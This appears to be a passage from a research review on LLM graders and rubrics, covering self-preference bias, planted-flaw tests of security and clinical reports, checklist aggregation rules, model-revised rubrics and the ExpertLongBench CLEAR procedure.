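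An experiment in Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, is more relevant. They took medical conversations and grading criteria from HealthBench and had Mistral-7B, a small model, write two replies for each criterion, one that met it and one that violated it. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, then graded both. The results for 493 pairs were:

| Verdicts | Share of pairs |
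|---|---|
| Passed only the reply meant to meet the criterion | 37.7% |
| Passed both | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 22.7% |
| Passed only the reply meant to violate it | 17.8% |

A keyword matcher would tend to pass both replies in a pair, because both deal with the same topic. Qwen passed both in only about a fifth of the pairs. Overall, it passed 59% of the replies meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, which looks more like trouble telling them apart than like keyword matching. Some of Mistral's replies may also not have met or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers inspected them. Keyword matching remains plausible, but this experiment provides little evidence for it, and results for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 may not apply to current graders.

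### Replacing or merging criteria

A grader can also apply a different standard from the one in its prompt. Jadhav and colleagues' graders deducted points for style despite explicit instructions not to. Chehbouni and colleagues describe two other studies. In one, Hu and colleagues found that LLMs often used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the prompt's definition, and confused separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. This confusion may contribute to the halo effect in sub-scores. In the other, Feuer and colleagues found that LLM graders gave some criteria much more weight than others without being told to.

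Sometimes researchers change the criterion themselves. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how three studies asked LLMs to grade fluency in SummEval, a standard set of human-rated summaries. The human raters had judged whether individual sentences were well written and grammatically correct, on a scale from 1 to 5. One study gave the LLM a new definition and a scale from 1 to 3, another added a confusing reference to "disfluency", and the third gave no definition. If an LLM given one of these prompts disagrees with the human raters, the prompt may be the cause.

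*Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024) tested four grading prompts on 60 master's essays in social science. GPT-4's agreement with human graders was low with all four, and changing the instructions made little difference. The study infers that GPT-4 graded general features of the writing instead of the stated criteria. That is possible, but a grader that followed its instructions would also give similar scores if the four prompts asked for similar things.

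Reversing a criterion is a stronger test, because a grader that follows the criterion should often change its verdict. Bagaria and colleagues did this for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with replies by two models. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's replies and 32.2% of the other's. Counting every unchanged verdict as a mistake, as they do, is probably too strict, because a reply that never mentions doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". In nearly all the unchanged verdicts, the reply failed both versions (82.4% and 64.7% of all cases). Replies rarely passed both versions (0.8% and 3.1%), which would be a clearer sign that the grader was ignoring the criterion.

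### Predicting the verdict from the rubric

Bagaria and colleagues also found that the text of a criterion predicts the verdict. They trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for medical text, to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B would mark a criterion as met, using only the criterion and not the conversation or the reply. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which of four models had written the replies. Criteria that Qwen marked as unmet tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "fail" and "not". Rubric text also predicted verdicts better than chance on a separate set of research questions.

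Certain wording may make the grader more likely to fail a reply, but some criteria are also harder to meet. More reports on wells will satisfy "mentions nitrate" than "explains why boiling the water doesn't remove nitrate". Anyone could predict this without reading the reports, and the prediction would hold even for a perfect grader. Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench also varied from criterion to criterion, so some of what PubMedBERT learned probably reflects real difficulty.

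Training the same program to predict physicians' verdicts would show how much of the effect is specific to LLM graders. A more direct test would be to reword each criterion without changing its meaning and check whether the verdict changes. Bagaria and colleagues did neither, and they acknowledge that they haven't established causation.

### Preference for the grader's own work

If a model ranks its own answers first, it may be biased or it may have written the best answers. Ansari and colleagues separated these possibilities by comparing how different graders ranked the same answer:

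bias = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the model that wrote the answer

A positive result means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. The average was 1.22 places out of eight, and all eight models had a positive bias. In the table, the average ranks are calculated from the published bias and the share of comparisons that each model's own answer won:

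| Model | Rank from the other graders | Rank from itself | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time. Its bias looks moderate because the other graders already ranked those answers about second on average, which left little room for a larger bias.

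A grader's preference for its own work may not show in its scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 0–5 scale than the other graders did, but ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen when a strict grader scores its own work low and everyone else's even lower. When a report is graded alone, the grader's general strictness may therefore matter more than its preference for its own work.

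Removing the five grading criteria left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Showing the graders which model had written each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on another sample of 200. The bias therefore doesn't depend on those criteria or on visible names. A more likely explanation is that a model applies similar standards when it writes and when it grades, but the experiment doesn't identify which features of an answer matter. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the results show that each model disagrees with other models about its own work, but not that physicians would agree with the other models.

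Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested graders on requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas", so the correct verdict was known. For each grader, they divided how often it wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. On a test of instruction following, 11 of 12 graders had a ratio above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two.

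The ratios were much higher for some graders on programming problems, reaching 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so a high ratio can come from a few errors. Part of the ratio could also reflect missing knowledge, because a model that misunderstands a problem may write a faulty program and then overlook the fault for the same reason.

Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference changed models' scores on HealthBench by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a group of LLM graders scored it. The effect was stronger for subjective matters such as communication than for accuracy, and some models, including Llama 4 Maverick, graded their own answers more harshly than others'. A majority vote of several graders reduced self-preference on the instruction-following test but didn't eliminate it.

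Comparisons of AI-written and human-written work are less controlled. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a GPT grader gave the maximum of 27 points to 19 of 20 Estonian essays written by GPT-4.1. It gave 764 student essays an average of 18.2, while human graders gave the same essays an average of 13.95. GPT-4.1 may have written better essays than most students, so the near-perfect scores don't establish self-preference.

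## Planted-flaw tests of whether the rubric or the model sets the standard

When an LLM grader passes bad reports or fails good ones, the person running it can switch to a stronger model or rewrite the rubric. To find out which matters more, researchers have to grade the same reports with several models and several rubrics, and know in advance which reports deserve to pass. One way to know this is to plant flaws in the reports.

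In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in short reports on computer security. They invented 12 cloud systems. For each one, they wrote an inventory of its settings and picked two weaknesses that a report had to mention. In one system, for example, anyone could read a folder of payroll files, and nothing recorded who did. Each system had two correct reports and four with a single flaw: a missing finding, an invented finding, a finding about the wrong part of the system or an exaggerated danger. Three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, graded the 72 reports with the inventories in their prompts.

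### The same reports under different rubrics

The researchers wrote six yes/no checks for each system, and Opus wrote another twelve from the inventory alone. A report passed only if the grader answered "yes" to every check. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed under these two checklists and two looser rubrics:

| Rubric | Sonnet 5.5 | Range across the three models |
|---|---|---|
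| Six hand-written checks | 95.8% | 95.8 to 100% |
| Twelve model-written checks | 4.2% | 0 to 4.2% |
| No criteria, only "pass" or "fail" | 100% | 100% |
| General 1-to-5 scale with a pass mark of 5 | 56.2% | 12.5 to 79.2% |

Sonnet caught every flawed report with either checklist, so the checklists differed only in how many good reports passed. Changing the checklist moved the pass rate by more than 90 percentage points. Changing the model, turning the checks into a paragraph, or having Sonnet score each check from 1 to 5 moved it by only about four points.

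Nearly every model-written check that failed a correct report required something the task didn't. One required the report to recommend closing public access to the payroll folder. That is sensible advice, but the reports only had to describe weaknesses.

Without criteria, the graders were far too lenient about omissions. Sonnet passed every report with a missing finding, Haiku passed 83% and Opus 75%. The graders only had to judge whether the text was a correct findings report, and a report can leave out a weakness and still contain only true sentences.

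The models clearly disagreed only under the general scale rubric. It listed three qualities to score but didn't describe what earned a 5, so each model applied its own standard for top marks. The pass mark mattered just as much. With a pass mark of 3, Sonnet passed 96% of the reports that were missing a finding. It passed 58% when the pass mark was 4 and none when it was 5.

The comparison favored the people who wrote the six checks, because they had also planted the flaws and decided what counted as correct. Opus had only the inventory and an instruction to write exactly twelve checks in order of importance. A security consultant who had to write twelve checks might well have required recommendations too. The experiment is better evidence that graders will enforce whatever checks they receive than that people write better checks than models do.

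*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model rubrics more fairly, using 1,147 pairs of chatbot answers. Both the people and the models wrote their rubrics from the instruction alone. Model graders picked the better answer 27 percentage points more often with the human rubrics than with their own, and extra computing time didn't close the gap. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, such as ones where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary work.

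### How a series of small errors fails good reports

When a report has to satisfy every check, even small error rates add up. If the checks make their errors independently, the pass rate on correct work is the product of the individual pass rates:

pass rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good reports and their errors are independent, 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good reports will pass all ten. That share would be 95% if the checks all failed the same reports, and 50% if no two failed the same one. Inspecting the checks one by one might not reveal the problem, because each is right about 95% of the good reports. In the security experiment, multiplying the checks' pass rates for each system predicted the actual pass rate to within 2 points across 12 versions of the rubrics.

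Extra checks are harmless if they rarely fail good work. Sonnet caught 52% of the flawed reports with two of the hand-written checks, 74% with four, and 100% with all six, and it passed 95.8% of the correct reports each time. By contrast, the four most important model-written checks alone failed 79% of the correct reports.

Asgari and colleagues repeated the test on RAGTruth, a public set of AI answers and news summaries in which people had marked statements that the source didn't support. They used 160 of these responses, half of them faithful to the source, and had Opus write ten general checks. Sonnet's results were:

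| Rubric | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

One check prohibited conclusions that the source didn't directly support, and it rejected more than half of the 40 faithful answers. One rejected answer said the software company Oracle had two chief executives because they had replaced its founder when he stepped down. The grader treated this as an unsupported inference, but the human annotators accepted it. Ten checks did less harm on SummEdits, a set of conversation summaries with human labels. They lowered the pass rate for correct summaries from 91% to 77% and raised the share of flawed summaries caught from 76% to 84%.

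### Changing the rule for combining the answers

The aggregation rule can matter more than the wording of the checks. Asgari and colleagues tested this on a larger set of 108 security reports, 36 of them correct. The additional reports came with inventories that listed one more weakness, which the checklist writers had not seen. Twelve were copies of correct reports that now counted as flawed because they didn't mention this weakness. They test whether a rubric works for a flaw that its writer didn't anticipate.

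Another checklist written by Opus, with an average of 7.7 checks per system, passed only 2 of the correct reports (5.6%) when a single "no" failed a report. Allowing one "no" raised this to 25 reports (69.4%). Three rounds of rewording by the model, without relaxing the rule, left the pass rate at 5.6%.

But allowing one "no" would make a good checklist far less useful. For the system with the payroll folder, five of the six flawed reports failed the hand-written checks, four of them on exactly one check. Under the looser rule, only one flawed report would have failed.

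A rule can also consider how severe each fault is. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from clinical notes and had a grader check each note for about 38 facts from the consultation. Averaging the answers hid the omissions, since notes with a missing fact scored 0.929 on average and complete notes scored 0.953. A threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same answers, but failing a note whenever the grader marked a critical fact as missing, caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate. The Polish examiners' rule about cardinal errors works the same way.

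### How accuracy can make a useless checklist look good

Researchers who plant flaws often end up with many more flawed reports than correct ones. If f is the share of flawed reports, then

accuracy = (1 − f) × pass rate on correct work + f × catch rate

The model-written checklist passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. The hand-written one passed 97.2% and caught 83.3%, because it missed all 12 unanticipated omissions. Their accuracy depends heavily on the test set:

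| Checklist | 90% of reports flawed | 50% of reports flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 89.3% | 52.1% |
| Hand-written | 84.7% | 90.3% |

On the first test set, the model-written checklist scores higher even though it fails almost everything. Failing every report would score 90%. The problem is obvious from the pass rate on correct work. Asgari and colleagues say the model-written checklist overtakes the other once more than 80% of the set is flawed, but their published rates put that point at about 86%.

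### Dividing credit and blame among the checks

Counting how often each check fails a report doesn't show whether the check is useful. Several checks may fail the same flawed report, and some of them may also fail good ones. Suppose that a checklist for well reports includes two checks:

- A: Does the conclusion follow from the comparison with the limits?
- B: Does the report recommend a treatment system?

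The report that called water with too much nitrate safe fails both A and B. A correct report on a clean well fails only B, because clean water needs no treatment.

Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among players. Imagine adding the checks to an empty rubric in random order. The first one that fails the report gets the credit, or the blame if the report was correct. For the flawed report, A and B each come first half the time, so each gets half the credit. For the correct report, B gets all the blame:

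| Check | Credit for the flawed report | Blame for the correct report |
|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | 0 |
| B | ½ | 1 |

When n checks fail a report, each gets 1/n of the credit if the report is flawed, or 1/n of the blame if it is correct. Total credit therefore equals the number of flawed reports caught, and total blame equals the number of correct reports failed.

In this example, removing B would let the correct report pass, and A would still catch the flawed one. Removing only A would also lose no catch, but removing both would let the flawed report through. The calculation therefore has to be repeated after each deletion, because once B is gone, A is the only check that fails the flawed report (a "unique catch").

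A check that receives no credit may still be necessary, because the labelled reports may not include the flaw it is meant to find. A checklist for reports on wells might need a question about arsenic even if none of the test reports got arsenic wrong.

### What labels taught a rubric

Asgari and colleagues then tried to repair the checklist that passed only 5.6% of correct reports. They showed 36 reports from four of the systems to Opus, each with the correct verdict and the grader's answers, and told it to work out the intended standard. The verdicts were "pass" or "fail", with no explanations.

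Opus revised the checklist once. It removed the requirement to recommend fixes, made several minor observations optional, and added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. The revised checklist passed between 81% and 83% of correct work and still caught every flaw it had caught before. With the open question, it caught all 12 unanticipated omissions.

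These figures include the four systems whose labels Opus had seen. On the other eight, the revised checklist passed 75% of correct reports. Opus had also seen some omissions of the same kind in the labelled examples, though it didn't know what the additional weaknesses in the other eight systems were.

Human labels helped on RAGTruth too. After Opus revised its ten checks using 48 labelled responses, the pass rate on other faithful responses rose from 43% to 71%, while the catch rate fell from 91% to 89%. Like the annotators, the new checks allowed paraphrase, light inference and small errors in minor details.

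### What happened when models revised a rubric without labels

A common way to improve a rubric is to have a model look for gaps and ambiguities. Asgari and colleagues did this for four rounds, starting once from the hand-written checks and once from the checks that labels had taught. The table shows the main change in each case:

| Model and restrictions | Correct reports passed (hand-written checks, 97% at the start) | Unanticipated omissions caught (label-taught checks, 100% at the start) |
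|---|---|---|
| Opus, two runs | 6% and 11% | 25% and 8% |
| Haiku | 6% | 67% |
| Sonnet | 64% | 25% |
| Opus, fixed number of checks | 72% | 17% |
| Opus, deletions and mergers only | 100% | 100% |

When the models revised the hand-written checklists, they mostly added checks that required advice on fixing the weaknesses. Opus increased the number of such checks from 1 to 13. Its revised checklists also caught 92% of the unanticipated omissions, up from none, but only because they failed almost every report.

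Opus deleted the open question about other weaknesses from the label-taught checklists in nearly every system, once calling it "vague". Sonnet turned the question into a list of items it had already identified, so an omission not on the list could pass. Across all revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had failed a correct report.

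Tests written by the same model didn't reveal the problem. In a separate attempt to repair the model-written checklist, the model wrote 72 sample reports and the verdict each should get, and the grader agreed on 71 or 72 of them in every round. The actual pass rate on correct work stayed at 5.6%. The sample reports meant to pass included recommendations, so the tests contained the same mistake as the checklist.

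The human-labelled data showed a similar decline. One round of self-review on RAGTruth lowered the pass rate on faithful responses from 71% to 46%, undoing most of the improvement from the labels. Deleting and merging checks was the safest kind of revision, but on SummEdits it produced longer combined checks, and the pass rate on consistent summaries fell from 78% to 71%.

Asgari and colleagues also tested rules for deciding which revisions to accept. The most reliable rule froze the checks that came from people or labels and blocked any new check that failed a report labelled correct. It kept nine of ten rubrics within five points of where they started. In the tenth, Sonnet had rewritten an important check so heavily that the software treated it as new and accepted it.

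### Whether a stronger model closes the gap

All the graders in that experiment were Claude models, so it can't show that the choice of model never matters. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested two model families on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six inexpensive set-ups, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and graded all the answers. Six set-ups using the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then graded the same answers.

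The cheaper graders' average scores, 86% to 89% of full marks, were almost the same as the stronger graders' 85% to 87%. Among the cheaper graders, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between graders explained 0.2%. These graders gave blank answer sheets 0 and official answers 99% on average.

Lin then removed parts of the grading material for 12 of the questions. The intraclass correlation shows how closely the six cheaper graders agreed:

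| Material in the prompt | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria hardly mattered with an official exam answer, which already shows what earns the marks. The criteria decided nearly everything in the security experiment, where the inventories listed facts without marking which ones a report had to mention, so the checks had to supply that part of the standard.

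Reports on open questions often have no official answer to compare against. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system for generating rubrics. When the system extracted criteria from an expert's answer, it tended to turn incidental details into requirements, which risked penalising other correct answers.

Lin's results are also weakest for essays, the work most like a report. The graders' scores for the six models' essays differed by no more than 0.04 of full marks, even with a rubric that described 26 levels. No human marked the essays, so we don't know whether they were equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart.

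Human markers might also have disagreed with the graders' other scores. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM graders agreed with each other on the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning more than three people did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but each LLM's correlation with the human consensus was only 0.16 to 0.33.

Experiments with human ratings suggest that stronger models often repeat the errors of cheaper ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gave several kinds of grader the same criteria for 5,003 judgments that people had already made. On the scaled criteria, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human raters. Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model improved accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points over the best single grader.

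Some of these shared errors may come from the rubric, because the graders and the human raters didn't have identical instructions. But the same study shows that the choice of model can matter a lot too. On essays by English learners, three LLM graders matched the human score 14% to 30% of the time. Perplexity's Decider, a model trained to choose between fixed answers, matched it 47% to 51% of the time with the same criteria. The human raters matched one another 51% of the time.

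Models using the same rubric can also differ in leniency. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with a DeepSeek model and set aside the responses on which they disagreed too much, about a quarter of the total. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score to 99.6% of these. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of planning briefs, some graders were more lenient than others by a roughly constant amount. Such a difference can change which briefs pass but not their order.

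A harder planted-flaw test gives little reason to expect a larger model to grade better. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) altered one passage in each of 200 research reports written by AI agents. A grader succeeded if it scored the original higher than the altered version, so a tie counted as a failure. With a rubric, the 14 models succeeded between 4.5% and 47.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 (43.5% against 38.0%), and Claude Opus 4.7 did only slightly better than the smaller Haiku 4.5 (35.0% against 32.5%). Grading the report in sections raised GPT-5.4 to 55.3%, a bigger gain than switching models gave in either pair.

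More reasoning can help graders catch some omissions. Fox and colleagues gave graders pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. Across eight versions of the grading prompt, graders ranked the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing (guessing would give 50%). On a smaller set of notes with omissions, more reasoning raised the rate for one version from 57% to 67%. Checking the facts one by one reached 79% without extra reasoning.

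### Real reports, whose flaws nobody has fully listed

In a planted-flaw test, the researchers know what is wrong with each report, whereas people writing a real rubric have to anticipate the flaws. In the security experiment, the hand-written checks caught every flaw they were designed for but none of the 12 unanticipated omissions. The open question in the label-taught rubric did catch those omissions, but the grader had an inventory that listed every weakness, which an inspector of a real system would rarely have.

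An expert's own report can't always fill this gap. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. A grader that treated such notes as complete would penalise a better report for including what the clinician had left out.

Real flaws can also be harder to find than planted ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers, and every system did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions inserted by an LLM. Some of the inserted passages didn't fit the surrounding text, which may have made them easier to spot. In *FLAWS* (2025), though, the best model found only 39.1% of the errors inserted into machine-learning papers, even with ten guesses per paper. Errors inserted by GPT-5 were generally harder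 to find than those inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the share found depends partly on which model inserted them.

The labels can be wrong as well. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a 32-point drop in a grader's accuracy from one language to another, which turned out not to be real. An LLM had written the test's wrong answers, and nothing checked whether they were suitable. Making a specific change to a correct text, as Fox and colleagues did, is safer because researchers can compare the two versions.

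Fox and colleagues took their graders from planted flaws to real work. They tested two methods on 261 notes that commercial AI systems had written, including 87 in which a panel had confirmed an omission. One method checked facts separately, and the other did everything in one long prompt:

| Method | Omissions caught, planted | False alarms, planted | Omissions caught, real | False alarms, real |
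|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| One prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both methods flagged far more of the real notes, including many that the panel had cleared. Some of these flags may have been correct. In a related experiment, the share of notes with something worth reporting ranged from 28% to 96% depending on how strict the standard was. Without a complete list of flaws, no one can tell how many of the flags were false alarms.

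The finding about overly strict checks should carry over better, because testing for such checks doesn't require a complete list of flaws. If a check fails nearly every report, including ones experts have approved, it probably requires something unnecessary. People can look for checks that fail most reports before anyone has labelled a report, although a check for a real and common flaw would also fail most of them.

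Both experiments also assume that someone can put the standard into writing. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 30 legal tasks and AI answers at three intended levels of quality. When practising attorneys scored the answers with rubrics, their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the intended order. When they compared pairs of answers instead, the correlation was 0.908. The intended order isn't necessarily the true one, and *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, notes that the rubrics came from an existing commercial test. Still, the attorneys could recognise differences in quality that their rubric scores barely reflected. According to the same review, GPT-5.4 reached only 0.20 with the rubrics and 0.38 with pairwise comparisons, the latter far below the attorneys' 0.908.

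## How checklist prompting works and what it changes

Checklist prompting breaks a broad criterion, such as "sound analysis", into yes/no questions before grading begins, so the grader doesn't have to decide what makes an analysis sound. The grader answers each question, ideally citing evidence from the text, and a program combines the answers into a score.

Take an invented report to a town council:

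> In January the council lowered the speed limit on Mill Road from 50 to 30 km/h. Injuries on the road fell from 12 in the previous year to 7. Traffic was 40% lighter than the year before because of a bridge closure. We conclude that the new limit prevented five injuries, and we recommend it for every main road in the district.

The figures don't support the conclusion. If the risk per vehicle had stayed the same, 40% less traffic would have meant about 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 injuries, so the bridge closure alone could explain nearly all of the fall. A road-safety engineer would probably send the report back. An LLM grader asked to score the analysis from 1 to 5 might still give it a 4, because the report includes before-and-after figures and discloses the bridge closure.

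### From one criterion to a score

A checklist for "sound analysis", with the answers a careful grader should give, might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the report give injury figures from before and after the change? | Yes | "from 12 in the previous year to 7" |
| 2. Does it mention anything else that changed in the same period? | Yes | "Traffic was 40% lighter" |
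| 3. Does the conclusion allow for those other changes? | No | "the new limit prevented five injuries" |
| 4. Do the data cover the kinds of road in the recommendation? | No | The data come from one road, but the recommendation covers "every main road" |

Two yeses out of four make 50%. With weights, the formula is

score = Σ(w × a) / Σw

where a is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and w is the weight of the question. If the third question has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1, the score falls to 2/6, or 33%.

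The most important difference here is that the second question only requires the writer to mention the bridge closure, while the third requires the writer to use it. This report would score 100% on a checklist with only the first two questions.

Each question should also cover a single point. If the grader answers "no" to "Does the report mention the lighter traffic and allow for it?", the writer can't tell which half went wrong.

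Quoted evidence makes the answers easier to check. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the report, but a reader has to confirm that they support the answer. When the answer is "no" because something is missing, the grader may have nothing to quote and has to search the whole text. Fox and colleagues' graders were much worse at noticing missing facts than added or altered ones, so these answers most need checking.

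### Who writes the questions, and how the grader answers them

Experts need time to write the questions. A model can write them in seconds but may require things that good work doesn't need, as Opus did when its checks for security reports required advice on repairs. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of expert-level tasks, combines the two approaches. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts the criteria from the task and an expert's reference answer. An expert then develops the draft into detailed criteria and labels each one essential, important or optional. At least one other expert in the same field reviews every criterion for accuracy, clarity and weight, and checks that it covers only one point.

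The grader can answer all the questions in one call or each in a separate call. In one prompt that Zhang and colleagues print, the grader compares two chatbot answers in a single call. It must go through the checklist in order and mark each item "Meets" or "Fails", and it may consider length or formatting only if the checklist mentions them.

Asking each checklist question in a separate call costs more. A 20-question checklist for 500 reports takes 10,000 calls instead of 500, and each call has to include the report again. But the answer to one question can't influence the next. Separate calls roughly halved the median halo effect in Sunkavalli's test, which suggests they can be worth the extra cost. A compromise is to put a few related questions in each call.

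### Gains in agreement, and with whom

Yes/no questions should make graders more consistent, because they leave less room for interpretation than a rating scale. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 grading models on several datasets. People defined the dimensions of quality and wrote the first questions, and an LLM expanded the list. Average agreement among the models was 0.45 higher than with earlier methods that used rating scales, and their scores varied less.

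The checklist scores also correlated strongly with human judgments, but the 0.45 gain is in how well the LLM graders agreed with each other. All 12 could agree that the Mill Road report mentions the bridge closure and still miss that the closure isn't reflected in its conclusion. The human judgments concerned general text generation, so they don't show how well the method would match the assessments of a road-safety engineer or a judge.

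In TICK (Targeted Instruct-evaluation with ChecKlists), a model writes all the questions, producing a new checklist for each instruction. *TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024) compared this with having the model score an answer directly. The checklists raised exact agreement between the model's judgments and human preferences from 46.4% to 52.2%, so the two still differed nearly half the time. Checklists also raised agreement among people scoring answers, though only from 0.194 to 0.256. These results come from general instructions to a chatbot, where a good answer rarely depends on professional knowledge.

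To check whether a grader answers the questions as an expert would, researchers need experts' answers to the same questions. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides expert verdicts on more than 7,000 response-criterion pairs. Comparing individual verdicts can reveal errors that cancel out in the total. For example, a grader that wrongly answered "no" to the first question about Mill Road and "yes" to the third would still get the correct score of 50%.

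### Checklists for professional documents

*ExpertLongBench*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, applies checklists to work much closer to professional reports. It has 1,050 samples from 11 tasks in nine domains:

| Domain | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Law | Summaries of civil-rights cases; statements of fact for child-welfare cases |
| Healthcare | Clinical notes |
| Medicine | Diagnostic reasoning |
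| Education | Tutoring responses; feedback on essays |
| Materials science | Explanations of how to synthesise a material |
| Chemistry | Descriptions of molecules |
| Biology | Descriptions of proteins |
| Finance | Summaries of companies' environmental and social reporting |
| Cybersecurity | Descriptions of risks |

Some of the documents are very long. A lawyer may need 20 to 40 hours to write a statement of fact from hundreds of pages of court transcripts.

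Experts designed or validated a checklist for each task. The one for civil-rights cases has 26 items and took the team and its legal researchers about 11 hours to develop. It covers facts such as the filing date, the remedy the plaintiffs wanted and whether a court can enforce the settlement. Some items apply only to certain cases, so a summary of a case that never settled doesn't lose points for omitting settlement terms.

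These items request information, and many can't have a yes/no answer. The yes/no decision comes later, in a procedure called CLEAR:

1. GPT-4o reads the expert's reference document and extracts what it contains on each item, or writes "N/A" if it contains nothing.
2. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, does the same for the document under evaluation.
3. GPT-4o compares the two entries for each item in both directions. It decides whether the new entry contains everything in the reference entry, and whether the reference entry contains everything in the new one.

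Recall is the share of items that pass the first comparison, and precision is the share that pass the second. The two are combined as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and then averaged over documents. Suppose that an expert's report on Mill Road lists one other change, the bridge closure, and a second report lists the bridge closure and new speed cameras. The second report passes on recall, because it includes everything in the expert's entry. It fails on precision, because the expert didn't mention cameras, even if the council really did install them. CLEAR therefore shares a weakness with other methods that use a reference, which can penalise a document for true information that the expert left out.

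The comparison is also all-or-nothing for each item. One example in GPT-4o's instructions covers the dates of all decrees in a case. The model's entry has 15 of the 17 dates in the reference, and the instructions give "no" as the correct verdict. A lawyer might accept that standard for a list of court orders, but it gives an entry missing two dates the same result as one with none of the right dates.

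### How well CLEAR's scores match experts

CLEAR relies on LLMs at every step, so each step can add errors. Two other LLMs checked GPT-4o's extraction from the experts' legal summaries and clinical notes. Both found all the required information in 90.3% of the legal items and 94.3% of the clinical ones. GPT-4o may therefore have omitted information from about one in ten legal references before the comparison began.

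There is less direct evidence comparing LLM graders with experts. According to Papernotes' *ExpertLongBench*, an apparently AI-written summary of the conference paper, GPT-4o's verdicts matched domain experts' 91.3% to 92% of the time on the descriptions of molecules and proteins.

That high agreement is less convincing for proteins because most of the protein items were wrong. In the benchmark's original comparison of 11 models, only 6% to 10% of those items matched the reference in both directions. If the experts judged a similar mix, a grader that always answered "no" would agree with them on about 90% of the protein items. The figure is more convincing for molecules, where about a third of the items matched. Measuring how often the grader rejects wrong items and accepts correct ones would show how much of the agreement reflects skill.

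Chemistry and biology also seem to be the easiest tasks for this kind of grading. To find a cheaper replacement for GPT-4o, the developers compared its scores with those of other models and combinations of models. The average correlations were:

| Task | Average correlation with GPT-4o's scores |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of molecules | 0.98 |
| Descriptions of proteins | 0.98 |
| Clinical notes | 0.83 |
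| Summaries of civil-rights cases | 0.70 |
| Statements of fact | 0.43 |

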